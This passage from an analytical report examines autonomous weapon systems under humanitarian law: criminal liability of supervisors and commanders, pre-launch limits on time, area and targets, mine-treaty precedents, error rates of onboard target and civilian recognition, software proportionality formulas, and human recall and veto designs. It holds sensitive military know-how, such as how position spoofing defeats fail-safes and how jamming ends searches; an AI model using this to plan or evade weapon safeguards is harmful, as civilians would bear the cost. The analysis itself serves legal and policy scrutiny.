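Suppose a supervisor watched on the drone's video as the refugees arrived, and had a working stop command but didn't use it. The supervisor knew what the planner didn't, but is difficult to hold criminally responsible because they didn't launch the attack and the Rome Statute has no general rule on crimes by omission. The states that negotiated the statute considered such a rule but dropped it because they couldn't agree.

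Marta Bo, who co-wrote the SIPRI study, has written separately about criminal responsibility for failing to stop autonomous weapons. The basic argument for such responsibility is that an omission can count as an act if the person had a legal duty to act, and that Article 57(2)(b) imposes that duty. On this argument, a supervisor who knows that the drone is about to kill 20 civilians, can prevent it and chooses not to has directed the attack against those civilians, just as if the supervisor had launched it.

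There are serious objections to prosecuting a supervisor for failing to stop an attack. The Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, and "directing" an attack does not obviously include failing to stop one. Article 57(2)(b) also does not specify who must cancel or suspend the attack, which makes it a poor basis for deciding who is criminally responsible. That objection is weaker if the army has assigned one person to watch the drone and given that person the power to stop it. Even then, the prosecution would have to prove that the command would have reached the drone in time, and that the supervisor understood what the video showed. For the crime of excessive harm, the prosecution must also show that the supervisor's failure counts as "launching" an attack, which is hard if the attack began before the supervisor had reason to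 stop it.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the law of armed conflict should borrow the concepts of intent and knowledge from criminal law. Bruun and colleagues report that some experts warn against it, since a commander's mistake is not necessarily a violation, let alone a war crime. Others reply that users of AWS need to know what level of knowledge the law expects of them, and that a comparison with the criminal standard would help. The warning is sound for Article 57(2)(b), because if a state broke the rule only when an individual had a guilty mind, an army could protect itself by keeping its supervisors ignorant.

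If a supervisor could have watched but was asleep, the state may have failed in its duty of constant care. But the supervisor didn't know about the refugees and so lacks the knowledge that the Rome Statute normally requires. Military law may still punish the neglect of duty.

### The commander

Under Article 28 of the Statute, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the one for planners and supervisors, but the article applies only if someone under the commander's control has committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one. If the planner lacked knowledge and the law doesn't treat the supervisor's inaction as a crime, the commander isn't liable under Article 28, even if they never asked what the drone was doing.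 If the supervisor's inaction is a crime, a commander who had heard of earlier failures to use the stop command and did nothing about them could be liable too.

Jensen answers the worry about accountability by spreading responsibility along the chain of command. But sharing a duty among many people does not give any of them the knowledge that a conviction requires. The refugees could die without anyone being a war criminal, because a planner was slightly too optimistic, a headquarters was slow to pass on a report and a supervisor had too many screens to watch.

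For cases like this, Jensen cites Laura Dickinson, an American legal scholar who favours administrative accountability through military inquiries, sanctions and reforms that don't depend on proving a crime. An inquiry can lead to both disciplinary action against the headquarters for its delay and a change in the procedure. The US military used this approach after Kunduz. The main drawback is that the armed forces usually investigate themselves.

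## Limits on time, area and targets set before launch

An inquiry after the strike cannot protect the refugees around the tank, but before launch the commander could have limited how long the drone searched, where it went and what it could strike. These limits don't need a radio link, so they still work when the enemy jams communications. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that the prospect of jamming makes such limits even more necessary.

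Each limit guards against some changes and misses others:

| Limit | Guards against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | Anything that happens after the deadline | Anything that happens before it |
| Bounded area | A target moving somewhere the staff never assessed | New arrivals inside the area; a ceasefire |
| Excluded zones | A tank stopping beside a known school or hospital | A clinic that opens after the launch |
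| Only objectives by nature | An object losing its military use, as a hotel does when troops leave | Civilians nearby; a crew that surrenders; a ceasefire |
| Cap on strikes | Changes after the last strike the cap allows | Anything before the first strike |
| Places or hours without civilians | The ordinary movements of civilians | People in flight; a loss of military advantage; a ceasefire |

### Limits on place, target and number

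A bounded area stops the drone from following a tank out of the fields and into a town, but only if the drone measures its position correctly. If it drifts across the boundary, a fail-safe can make it stop, destroy itself or return to a set place, according to Boulanin and colleagues. But if the enemy feeds it false position signals, the drone may be over the town while its computer places it in the fields, and the fail-safe won't trigger.

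Excluded zones restrict the attacker very little. In the Lieber Institute article, Trumbull suggests programming a drone not to fly within 500 feet of schools. Each zone would cover about 0.028 square miles, so 50 of them would take up less than 1.5% of a 100-square-mile search area. Omitting these zones would be hard to justify. But they protect only schools marked on the map, and at Minab the target data labelled the school as a military building. Boulanin and colleagues would also exclude areas where civilians are likely to be. This takes up more of the search area but doesn't depend on every building being labelled correctly.

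Restricting the weapon to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, rules out hotels and requisitioned vehicles as targets. It also makes misidentification less likely. The ICRC points out, for example, that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of an enemy submarine. In the illustrative model, though, nearly all of the risk came from a tank's surroundings.

A cap on strikes limits how much harm an outdated plan can do and prevents further strikes in surroundings that the first one has changed, but it does not make the first strike safer. If an autonomous weapon had attacked the train at Grdelica, a cap of one strike would have prevented the second bomb. A loitering munition can strike only once, but a commander who launches twenty of them has allowed twenty strikes. For this reason, the ICRC wants to limit the number of strikes in an operation.

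Keeping civilians away reduces risk the most in the model, where their arrival accounts for 1.5 of the 2 percentage points of hourly risk. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a navy can declare and enforce an exclusion zone at sea, and that an army can put up barriers with warning signs on land. However, an army can fence only land it holds, and a drone looking for enemy tanks usually searches land the enemy holds. There the commander has to rely on places and hours that are normally empty, such as a desert or a country road at night, although people fleeing a bombardment may pass through at any hour.

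### Setting an expiry time

A commander can calculate an expiry time from two numbers: the rate r at which changes invalidate the plan, and the highest risk p that the commander will accept at the end of the search. In the decay model, the longest acceptable time is

T = −ln(1 − p) / r,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small risks this is close to p divided by r. Accepting a 5% risk at a rate of 2% an hour gives about 2.5 hours, or 2 hours 34 minutes by the exact formula.

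The time limit should run from when the staff last checked the facts, which may be well before the launch. Suppose the limit is 154 minutes. A surveillance aircraft leaves the area at 8:30, the operator activates the drone at 9:00, and the drone reaches the search area at 9:40. The plan expires at 11:04, which leaves 84 minutes for the search. If the limit ran from activation instead, the drone would search until 11:34, and the risk at the end would be about 6%.

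If a ceasefire is due at 10:30, the search has to end by then, whatever the formula allows.

The accepted risk should depend on what could go wrong. A commander might tolerate 10% over farmland but only 1% near a market:

| Rate of change | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% an hour | 5 hours | 26 hours | 53 hours |
| 2% an hour | 30 minutes | 2.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 10% an hour | 6 minutes | 31 minutes | 63 minutes |

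Because the rate is so uncertain, the expiry time at a 5% risk could be anything from half an hour to more than a day. It seems sensible to base the expiry time on the highest rate the evidence supports, and to extend it only after removing a cause of change. For example, keeping civilians out of the area would cut the rate from 2% to 0.5% an hour and extend the expiry time from 2.6 hours to about ten.

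CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a think-tank paper by the former US deputy defense secretary Robert Work, describes how the US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s searched for its target. The missile flew towards an enemy ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the area that the ship could have reached at top speed since the launch. A ship doing 30 knots could be up to 15 nautical miles away after half an hour, so the search area would be a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area would be four times as large. Delay therefore enlarges the area that the weapon has to search, while the staff's knowledge of what is in that area gets older.

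### When the change comes early

An expiry time gives no protection before the deadline. In the model, a plan that still holds is as likely to fail in the next minute as in any later one. At a failure rate of 2% an hour, the plan has a 1% chance of failing within half an hour of the last check, whether the drone's time limit is 2.5 hours or 24. If refugees reach the tank ten minutes after the check, the timer will not stop the drone from attacking there during the rest of its search.

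Staff can also defeat a short time limit by launching one drone after another with the same settings. Ten consecutive searches of 2.4 hours fill a day, so the tenth drone flies on a plan that is nearly a day old. If staff check the facts before each launch, no strike relies on facts much more than 2.4 hours old.

American troops faced a version of this problem in the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition aircraft had scattered Gator mines, which destroy themselves after a preset time. Human Rights Watch reprints a warning to US forces that the rapid Allied advance might take them into Gator minefields that were still active. Even if the timers worked perfectly, the mines could endanger the side that had laid them, because its troops could arrive before the mines destroyed themselves.

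### Time limits on mines

States first set time limits on such weapons in naval warfare. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 requires drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour, anchored mines as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

The hour starts when control of the mine is lost, not when the mine is laid. Under the other two rules, a particular event disarms the weapon, so there is no time limit. This can work better than a timer, since the weapon becomes safe whether the event comes early or late. But it works only for events the weapon can detect, such as a broken cable, and not for events like the signing of a peace treaty. For anchored mines that stay in place, the convention asks states only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time".

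The convention applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party to it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, and it effectively leaves out modern mines that react to a ship without contact. The history concludes that the convention has still influenced customary law.

The 1996 treaty on land mines sets numbers. The Technical Annex of *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually known as Amended Protocol II, covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and hand-laid ones outside marked areas. They need two mechanisms. Self-destruction blows the mine up or otherwise destroys it. Self-deactivation disables it permanently when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. The design must ensure that:

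- no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days;
- no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days.

In a field of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may therefore still be live after 30 days, and up to 10 after 120 days. If 1,000 fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them, a success rate of 99%. A battery is a good backup because it runs down without a signal or moving parts.

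Hand-laid mines may omit both mechanisms if troops mark, fence and monitor the area and clear the mines before abandoning it. Under the treaty, keeping civilians out can thus substitute for a time limit. The treaty also allows mines that throw fragments in one direction to stay in place for up to 72 hours without a marked and fenced perimeter if the unit that laid them is nearby and soldiers keep civilians out.

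Scattered anti-vehicle mines have no limit in days, but as far as feasible they must have a backup feature that stops them working when they no longer serve their military purpose. The ICRC uses nearly the same words for AWS that nobody can monitor and deactivate. The end of the military purpose is the change that matters, but a timer can only approximate it, because someone has to guess beforehand when it will come.

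The United Nations' treaty status record, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, lists 107 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. China and Belarus postponed complying with some of the self-destruction rules, which the treaty allowed for up to nine years.

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) combines several kinds of limit. It bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, but exempts a munition if:

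1. it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
2. each weighs more than four kilograms;
3. each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
4. each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
5. each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The first condition effectively caps the number of strikes. According to CNAS, the American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small weapons that each select an armoured vehicle. That number disqualifies the bomb, however accurate the weapons are. The convention sets no deadline or maximum failure rate for the electronics.

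### How well self-destruction worked

The main field evidence comes from Kuwait, and the US military disputes it. POGO's *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, a watchdog group's account of an audit for Congress, reports that US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in 1991. At a reported dud rate of 0.01%, about 12 should have failed, but a contractor clearing one of Kuwait's seven battlefield sectors found 1,977 duds.

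If all of these were self-destructing mines, at least 1.7% of the total failed, more than 160 times the expected rate. That would have met the 10% limit that states adopted five years later. If the other six sectors had as many failures each, the rate would be about 12%, above the limit. The count doesn't show how many of the failed mines were still dangerous, since a mine that fails to destroy itself may be harmless because its battery is dead.

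GAO's audit, *Information on U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War* (2002), found that the effect of using the mines was unknown. The Department of Defense objected that the auditors had confused mines with other unexploded ordnance, which made the mines look less reliable than they were. According to POGO, the Department offered no figures of its own. The dispute leaves the true failure rate uncertain, but it is a good reason not to rely on a manufacturer's figure for a drone's timer until someone has tested the timer in field conditions.

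In 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines altogether. According to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority thought restrictions like those of 1996 were not enough to deal with the mines' indiscriminate effects. More reliable timers would not have solved this problem. A mine that always destroys itself on day 30 can still kill a farmer on day two, because anyone who steps on it sets it off.

The mine ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines, so these states cared more about what sets a mine off than how long it lasts. The ICRC likewise proposes banning AWS that target people and restricting those that target objects. It credits the mine ban with a vast decrease in victims, but acknowledges that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would leave the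 ban.

### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

Trumbull notes that AWS have the military advantage of finding targets whose location the operator doesn't know at activation. Tight limits take away much of this advantage. Suppose a mobile missile launcher comes out of hiding at random, on average once every 12 hours. A drone that searches for 84 minutes has only an 11% chance of being there when the launcher comes out, compared with 86% if it could search for 24 hours. If the commander already knew where and when the launcher would appear, they could use an ordinary missile instead.

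After the Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System to find launchers that fired and drove off. It could fly as far as 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. CNAS reports that it passed its tests but never entered service because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended strikes was too high, especially in longer or wider searches. A data link could have solved this problem, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

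The usual reply is that armed forces already accept such limits, since they mostly use AWS away from civilians and under supervision. The ICRC notes that many of these weapons are also fixed in place. Work, who defends the use of AWS, writes that the US military has restricted its own by type of target, search area and duration. He opposes a blanket rule that a person must supervise every weapon in real time.

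This reply shows that an AWS can be worth having within tight limits, but it is less convincing for weapons that must search for their targets. A gun that defends a ship can wait for missiles to approach, so a small area and a narrow target profile barely reduce its effectiveness. Each hour or square mile that the commander removes makes a drone looking for a hidden launcher less likely to succeed.

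Boulanin and colleagues found that no single combination of limits suits every situation, and a strict limit on place or target can justify a looser one on time. CAPTOR, an American mine that entered service in 1979, lay anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Work considers the risk of an unintended strike extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A drone over a town has none of these advantages, so its expiry time has to be short. Even in deep water, the mine could attack a submarine heading home after a ceasefire, because it would sound the same as one on its way to attack.

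## Checks the weapon makes before it strikes

Limits set before launch use only what staff know at launch. A weapon can also test part of the plan again just before it strikes, using its own sensors and without a radio link. The process usually runs like this:

1. The sensors scan the area, and the software marks anything that might be a target.
2. The software compares each candidate with the target profile and gives the match a score.
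3. It compares the score with a confidence threshold that people set beforehand.
4. In some designs, it also searches the surroundings for civilians.
5. The weapon strikes, waits for a better look or withdraws.

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on radar images, similarly divides recognition into detecting a possible target and then classifying it.

### Harpy and SPICE-250

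The Harpy drone attacks radars whose signals match its library. It aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact, according to the manufacturer's description that Sari relies on. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) advertises the weapon as "fire and forget", so nobody has to supervise the dive.

A match confirms that a radar of a hostile type is present and switched on, but not who controls it. A radar that the attacker's own troops captured an hour ago would still match if they left it running. If the radar shuts down and the Harpy aborts, the attacker loses fairly little, because the radar can't guide missiles at aircraft overhead while it is off. But the enemy can save the radar by keeping it off until the Harpy runs out of fuel.

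The SPICE-250, an Israeli glide bomb with a range of 100 kilometres, can recognise targets by their appearance. Valpolini (2019), in *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250*, reproduces the manufacturer's account, in which the pilot selects a type of target during the flight and allocates a target to each bomb. The bomb then flies to the area, finds the target with its camera and homes in, with or without a person supervising. In this use, the SPICE-250 is not an AWS, because the pilot has already chosen the target. Sari therefore imagines a broader use, in which the weapon searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, ranks the ones it finds and tracks the selected target until impact.

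A radar signal is part of what makes a radar a military objective, but a camera relies on features such as outline and texture, which are only proxies for that legal category. How well these proxies work depends on the training data. In C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), Rafael manager Gideon Weiss said recognition becomes more robust as the data become more representative of the target. He left it to users to define the recognition probabilities. Tracking is separate from recognition and keeps the weapon on the object it identified if that object drives off or another vehicle passes it.

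Sari worries a weapon that adjusts its own target profiles would make it unclear whether it was applying a human legal judgment or making a new one. Rafael's account suggests that the SPICE-250 learns before the strike, from models that people load, so the worry applies more to possible successors.

SPICE bombs have another mode for fixed targets. According to Janes, it compares the live camera image with reference data stored before the mission. This corrects navigation errors, but it would not have saved the school at Minab, because the building was where the target data placed it. A scene match would have confirmed only that the weapon had reached the planned location.

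| Part of the plan | Harpy | SPICE-250, in Sari's broader use |
|---|---|---|
| The object is of the right type | Rechecked from its radar signal | Rechecked from its appearance |
| It is still the same target | Aborts if the signal stops | Tracks the object until impact |
| Few or no civilians are nearby | As the planner judged | As the planner judged; Rafael's announcement mentions no check for people |
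| The strike is worth the expected harm | As the planner judged | As the planner judged |
| Orders still allow the attack | As the planner judged | As the planner judged, unless someone uses the data link |

### The same sensor in a different scene

Even the recheck of the target's type becomes less reliable if the mix of vehicles changes. In the Lieber Institute article, Trumbull's imaginary drone recognises 99% of the armoured vehicles it sees but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. With V armoured vehicles and B buses in the area, the share of its identifications that are really buses is

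0.10B / (0.99V + 0.10B).

Suppose the staff plan for 10 armoured vehicles and 10 buses. If the drone examines each of them once, it will on average identify 9.9 armoured vehicles correctly and mistake one bus for an armoured vehicle, so about 9% of the vehicles it identifies as armoured are buses. If nine of the armoured vehicles then leave and 10 more buses arrive, that share rises to about 67%, although the sensor and software work exactly as before.

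People can respond by raising the confidence threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the error for buses from 10% to 1%, but also cuts correct recognition of armoured vehicles from 99% to 90%:

| In the search area | Buses among identifications | With the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 armoured vehicles, 10 buses | 9% | 1% |
| 1 armoured vehicle, 20 buses | 67% | 18% |
| No armoured vehicles, 20 buses | 100% | 100% |

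In the last row, the plan is completely out of date because every vehicle the drone was sent to find has left. If the drone examines each bus once and its errors are independent, it has an 88% chance of mistaking at least one bus for a target. The stricter threshold reduces this to 18%, which is still high for an area with no targets.

This also affects the legal standards for doubt. A match in the first scene easily passes Norway's more-likely-than-not test, but a match in the second fails because two out of three matches there are buses. A high score on the screen doesn't prove that a match passes the test, because a recognition program's scores usually reflect the mix of objects in its training data, which may differ from the mix in the streets below. In principle, software could count the buses it recognises and require stronger evidence when there are many. Staff could also set the threshold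 for the worst mix they expect and accept that the drone will miss more tanks.

### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

The calculation assumes that the 99% and 10% stay fixed, but recent tests show that error rates can change a great deal when conditions differ from those in training. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images of two simple landscapes, sandstone and bare soil. The network named the right type in 96.8% of new images from those landscapes, but in only 22.8% of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes.

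To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained the network on the background alone. It still scored 75.6% in the familiar landscapes, but only 6.9% in the new ones, not far above the 2.5% expected from guessing. Much of the original accuracy therefore came from the ground around the vehicles. When the network was given only the vehicles, its score in the new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background explains only part of the failure.

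Accuracy also fell as the viewing angle moved further from those used in training. It averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and 26% when the difference was 45 degrees. In another test, the network had training images from the test angle for 30 of the 40 types but not for the other ten. At a 45-degree difference, it classified 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the other 30. Shaya warns that gaps in a library lead to confident wrong answers rather than an answer of "unknown". The published results show which type the network picked but not how confident it was, so a confidence threshold might catch some of these errors.

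Naming one of 40 civilian models is much harder than telling a tank from a bus, so 22.8% is not an estimate of how a weapon would perform. The size of the drop is more useful, and nobody could have predicted it from the 96.8%. Shaya suggests a simple safeguard. Since a system can measure its own viewing angle, it can refer the image to an analyst when the library has nothing from a similar angle. A drone without a communications link could withdraw instead.

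Detecting people from the air is also difficult. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 80 videos from sites in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The task was only to find people and vehicles, not to tell tanks from cars. The best detector scored 29.3% on average precision, a measure that rewards finding every object and penalises false detections. On small objects seen from the air, no detector exceeded 10% on a stricter version of the measure.

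In this test, "small" meant less than about 32 by 32 pixels. If an image 640 pixels wide covers 100 metres of ground, a person lying down is about 11 pixels long. The civilians who are most important to detect may therefore be the hardest for a drone's software to detect.

These scores make the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. The stricter measure penalises a badly drawn box around an object, and some detectors lost points for leaving out a tank's gun barrel. Liezenga and colleagues also hadn't trained the detectors on military footage. Extra training on civilian drone videos raised the best aerial score from 18.7% to 27.1%, and armies with large collections of their own footage can presumably do better. The test doesn't measure any fielded weapon, but it is a good reason to doubt that a manufacturer can give a drone a working check for civilians just by adding civilian software.

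A threshold that worked in the laboratory can also be wrong in flight. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) examined a small indoor drone that obeys hand signals only from a person whose face it recognises. With the threshold unchanged, the face check wrongly rejected people 23 times as often on the drone's own video as on the standard test images. This error made the drone too cautious. A similar drop in a weapon's ability to recognise tanks would make it miss targets, but in a check for civilians it would lead the weapon to kill people it should have spared.

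### Recognising surrender and injury

DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* explains that both Additional Protocols forbid attacks on a person who has expressed an intention to surrender. A weapon would have to infer that intention from posture and movement. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports a common objection that autonomous weapons can't read the subtle cues that set apart people who are surrendering, wounded or unconscious. The ICRC considers such signals so dependent on context that recognizing them is "extremely challenging" for a machine.

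No published test appears to measure how well any weapon recognises surrender. DroneXL (2026) reports that Russian soldiers near Kharkiv surrendered to explosive drones and a ground robot, with no Ukrainian soldier in the area. This is good evidence that soldiers will try to surrender to machines, but remote operators could watch them on video, so it doesn't show that software can recognise a surrender.

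Research on recognising injuries is further along, because armies want drones to help medics. Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *ATRACT*, used a small drone to film cadets acting out six behaviours. Four represented injury (an injured arm, an injured head, limping, and walking then collapsing), and the other two were crawling and running. The system identified the right behaviour 85.7% of the time.

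That result would be hard to repeat with a weapon. The cadets were healthy and followed a script. Chest straps transmitted their heart and breathing rates, but an enemy soldier won't be wearing one. The researchers also altered some of the readings with a model built from hospital patients' records. The categories don't match the legal ones either, because a soldier who limps may still be fighting, and one who crawls may be badly wounded.

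Robots in the DARPA Triage Challenge, a US government competition, have to assess casualties without touching them. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes field tests in which ground and aerial robots checked 20 simulated casualties for signs such as severe bleeding, through fog and dust. In earlier runs, described in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), the robots had up to 30 minutes, whereas a diving munition has seconds. The consequences of a mistake also differ, because a medical robot that treats a healthy soldier as wounded wastes a medic's time, but a weapon that makes the opposite mistake kills someone whom the law protects.

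### Withdrawing when civilians appear

A weapon that withdraws whenever civilians may be affected doesn't have to weigh harm against advantage, but it can lose many targets. Suppose civilians are near 40% of the tanks that a drone finds, and its software wrongly reports people near a fifth of the other tanks. The drone would then attack at most 48% of the tanks it finds. In a town, where software has to assume that any house may be occupied, the figure could be close to zero.

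A drone that withdraws when it detects people near its target, then returns to try again, may eventually attack with them still there. If the software overlooks a family beside a tank on one pass in ten, the chance that the drone attacks within seven passes is about 52%. This assumes that each pass is an independent chance to see the family. If a tree hides them every time, the drone may attack on the first pass. One remedy is to bar the drone from a target for the rest of the mission once it has detected people there. This lets a single passer-by protect the tank even after leaving, but allowing the drone to return gives the software more chances to miss people.

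The drone must also make its last check early enough to turn away. If it makes that check five seconds before impact, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can move about 70 metres before the drone hits.

Withdrawal therefore works best in places that planners expect to be empty. There it seldom prevents a strike on a target, and it protects refugees whom nobody expected. This fits the view of Afonso Seixas-Nunes, whom Sari cites, that people will use AWS only on missions where they foresee no risk of breaking the law. An army that relied on withdrawal over a town would carry out few strikes, and those would go ahead largely because the software had failed to detect people.

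### Calculating proportionality in software

Some researchers would have the weapon weigh the harm itself. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, express the proportionality rule as a ratio. An attack is lawful if

IH / MA ≤ p,

where IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians, MA is the military advantage and p is the highest acceptable ratio. Their imaginary system uses machine learning to interpret the battlefield and written rules to apply the law, so that people can inspect its reasoning. It repeats the tests until the moment when nobody can undo the decision to use force. For a loitering drone that could be the start of the dive, hours after activation.

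Suppose staff give the destruction of a tank a value of 4 and set p at 0.5 expected deaths per unit of value. The drone may then attack if it expects no more than two deaths. At 15:00 it detects three people beside the tank, expects all three to die, and holds its fire. Checking at that point is better than relying on an estimate from 9:00. But suppose the commander called off the offensive at noon, and destroying the tank is now worth only 1. The limit should have fallen to half a death, but the drone would still accept two because its cameras can't observe what the tank's destruction is worth to the attacker.

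The ratio also causes problems when the software chooses between methods of attack. Kwik and colleagues would have it pick the method with the lowest ratio. Suppose a small warhead would cause one expected death for an advantage of 2, and a large one three expected deaths for an advantage of 10. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.3, so the software picks the large warhead. A commander might do the same, but only after deciding that the extra advantage was worth two more expected deaths.

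A more basic objection is that the law provides no units for military advantage and no value for p. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, observes that targeting law leaves much to the judgment of a "reasonable commander", whereas software needs precise parameters. Vestner expects the use of AI to make the law itself more objective. That could help, since lawyers can examine a number before the attack but not a commander's instinct. But two armies could choose very different values of p and both call their software compliant.

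Kwik and colleagues set out to show that a programmer could write down the legal tests, and they mostly succeed. They do not claim that anyone can build the modules their system needs. Supplying the inputs is harder than writing the tests. If the software misses half the people around a tank, it will apply the rule correctly but count only half the harm.

### Changes that no onboard sensor can detect

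A drone with perfect sensors and a flawless formula would still miss changes that leave no trace at the target, such as a ceasefire, a cancelled raid or a new entry on the no-strike list. Unless staff knew of the change before launch, someone has to learn of it and message the drone. Until that message arrives, a ceasefire may make a strike more likely, because crews who believe the fighting has stopped may drive their tanks out of cover, where the drone can recognise them more easily.

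## Human monitoring and recall during the interval

Suppose a ceasefire begins at noon while a drone is still searching for tanks. For the drone's own side to stop it, five things have to happen: someone notices the change, the news reaches the drone's supervisor, the supervisor judges it, a command reaches the drone, and the drone carries it out while it still can. If any step fails, the drone keeps searching. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chain works only about 77% of the time.

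Some weapons already have the link that the fourth step needs. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for weapons testing, the Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile can communicate and switch targets in flight. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a test in which the missile took a photograph, sent it to a fleet headquarters by satellite and then circled to await instructions. A searching drone could use the same kind of link, although the Tomahawk itself is not an AWS. Boulanin and colleagues found that makers intend most loitering munitions to have a human supervisor, who watches either through the munition's sensors and radio or through separate surveillance.

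### How long a recall takes

The times in this example are invented, to show how the steps add up:

| Step | Time | What could make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the change | 5 seconds | Nobody is watching that place |
| The news reaches the supervisor | 2 seconds | The observer is in another unit and doesn't know whom to call |
| The supervisor judges it | 20 seconds | The picture is unclear, or other weapons need attention |
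| The command reaches the weapon | 2 seconds | The link is weak or jammed |
| The weapon breaks off | 3 seconds | The weapon is travelling too fast to turn quickly |

The total is 32 seconds. In that time, a weapon flying at 250 metres a second covers 8 kilometres. A slow, propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres a second covers only 1.6 kilometres but still needs 32 seconds' notice.

If a family walks up to the tank just as a ten-second final dive begins, the weapon hits 22 seconds before the recall could take effect. A quicker supervisor would not save them, because the other four steps alone take 12 seconds. Operators who steered missiles away at the last moment could skip most of these steps because they controlled the missile directly. Without direct control, only the weapon's own checks can respond to something that happens during the dive.

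A 32-second delay hardly matters if the plan fails earlier in the search. If the ceasefire starts at noon and the drone would strike at 15:01, its supervisor has three hours to recall it. In the illustrative model, with a 2% chance of change each hour, the chance that the plan fails in the last 32 seconds before a strike is about 0.02%. But the chain can take far longer. At Kunduz, headquarters took about 18 minutes to realise the mistake after MSF's first call. With a delay that long, the chance that the plan fails too late for a recall would be about 0.6%.

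Supervisors can also be slow to notice problems on their own screens. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people controlling several drones, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) estimate that an operator who has lost track of the situation may take from seconds to minutes to recognise a problem.

### Video, reports, permissions and vetoes

Designers can give the supervisor a more or less active part in the search. The designs differ most in what happens when no message gets through:

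| Design | The supervisor's task | If no message gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | Watch, and send a stop command if needed | The weapon keeps searching and may strike |
| Periodic reports | Read each report, and send a stop command if needed | The weapon keeps searching and may strike |
| Renewed permission | Confirm at fixed times that the search may go on | The weapon stops when the last permission expires |
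| Veto window | Reject a proposed strike within a set time | The weapon strikes |
| Group command | Stop many weapons at once | Any weapon that misses the command keeps searching |

Continuous video gives the earliest warning of anything that comes into view. However, the camera shows only the ground near the drone, so operators can't see a village that the drone will reach in ten minutes. Someone also has to watch the video for the whole flight. A 24-hour search therefore needs several shifts of staff, and most of the video they watch will show only fields.

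Periodic reports take less of the supervisor's time and the link's capacity than continuous monitoring. If a drone reports every 30 minutes, a change that only its camera can detect goes unseen for 15 minutes on average, and the drone may strike in the meantime. Events could also trigger reports. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat that crosses the ocean by itself until it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. A remote operator then takes over. A drone could similarly call its supervisor when people appear near a target. The supervisor would have much less to watch, but would learn only of people the software detected.

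With renewed permission, the weapon may attack only while it holds a valid permission, which expires unless the supervisor extends it. If each permission lasts 30 minutes, a drone stops attacking within half an hour of the link failing or the supervisor falling asleep. This is much slower than a stop command, so a drone that accepts both is better protected than one that accepts only one. The military disadvantage is that the enemy can end a search by jamming the link until the permission expires.

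Renewing permissions can also become a formality. Twenty drones with half-hour permissions need 960 renewals a day, or one every 90 seconds. Nobody could check the latest orders, the no-strike list and the reports of civilian movement that often. It would make more sense to renew permission for all the drones in one area together, after staff have rechecked the plan.

With a veto window, the drone finds a tank, sends its supervisor a picture and strikes after a set time unless the supervisor objects. Engineers call this management by exception. Under management by consent, the weapon waits for approval instead. Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* puts consent at level 5 and a veto at level 6 on a ten-level scale of automation. Of the two designs, only the one with a veto is an AWS, because it can strike a target without a person's approval.

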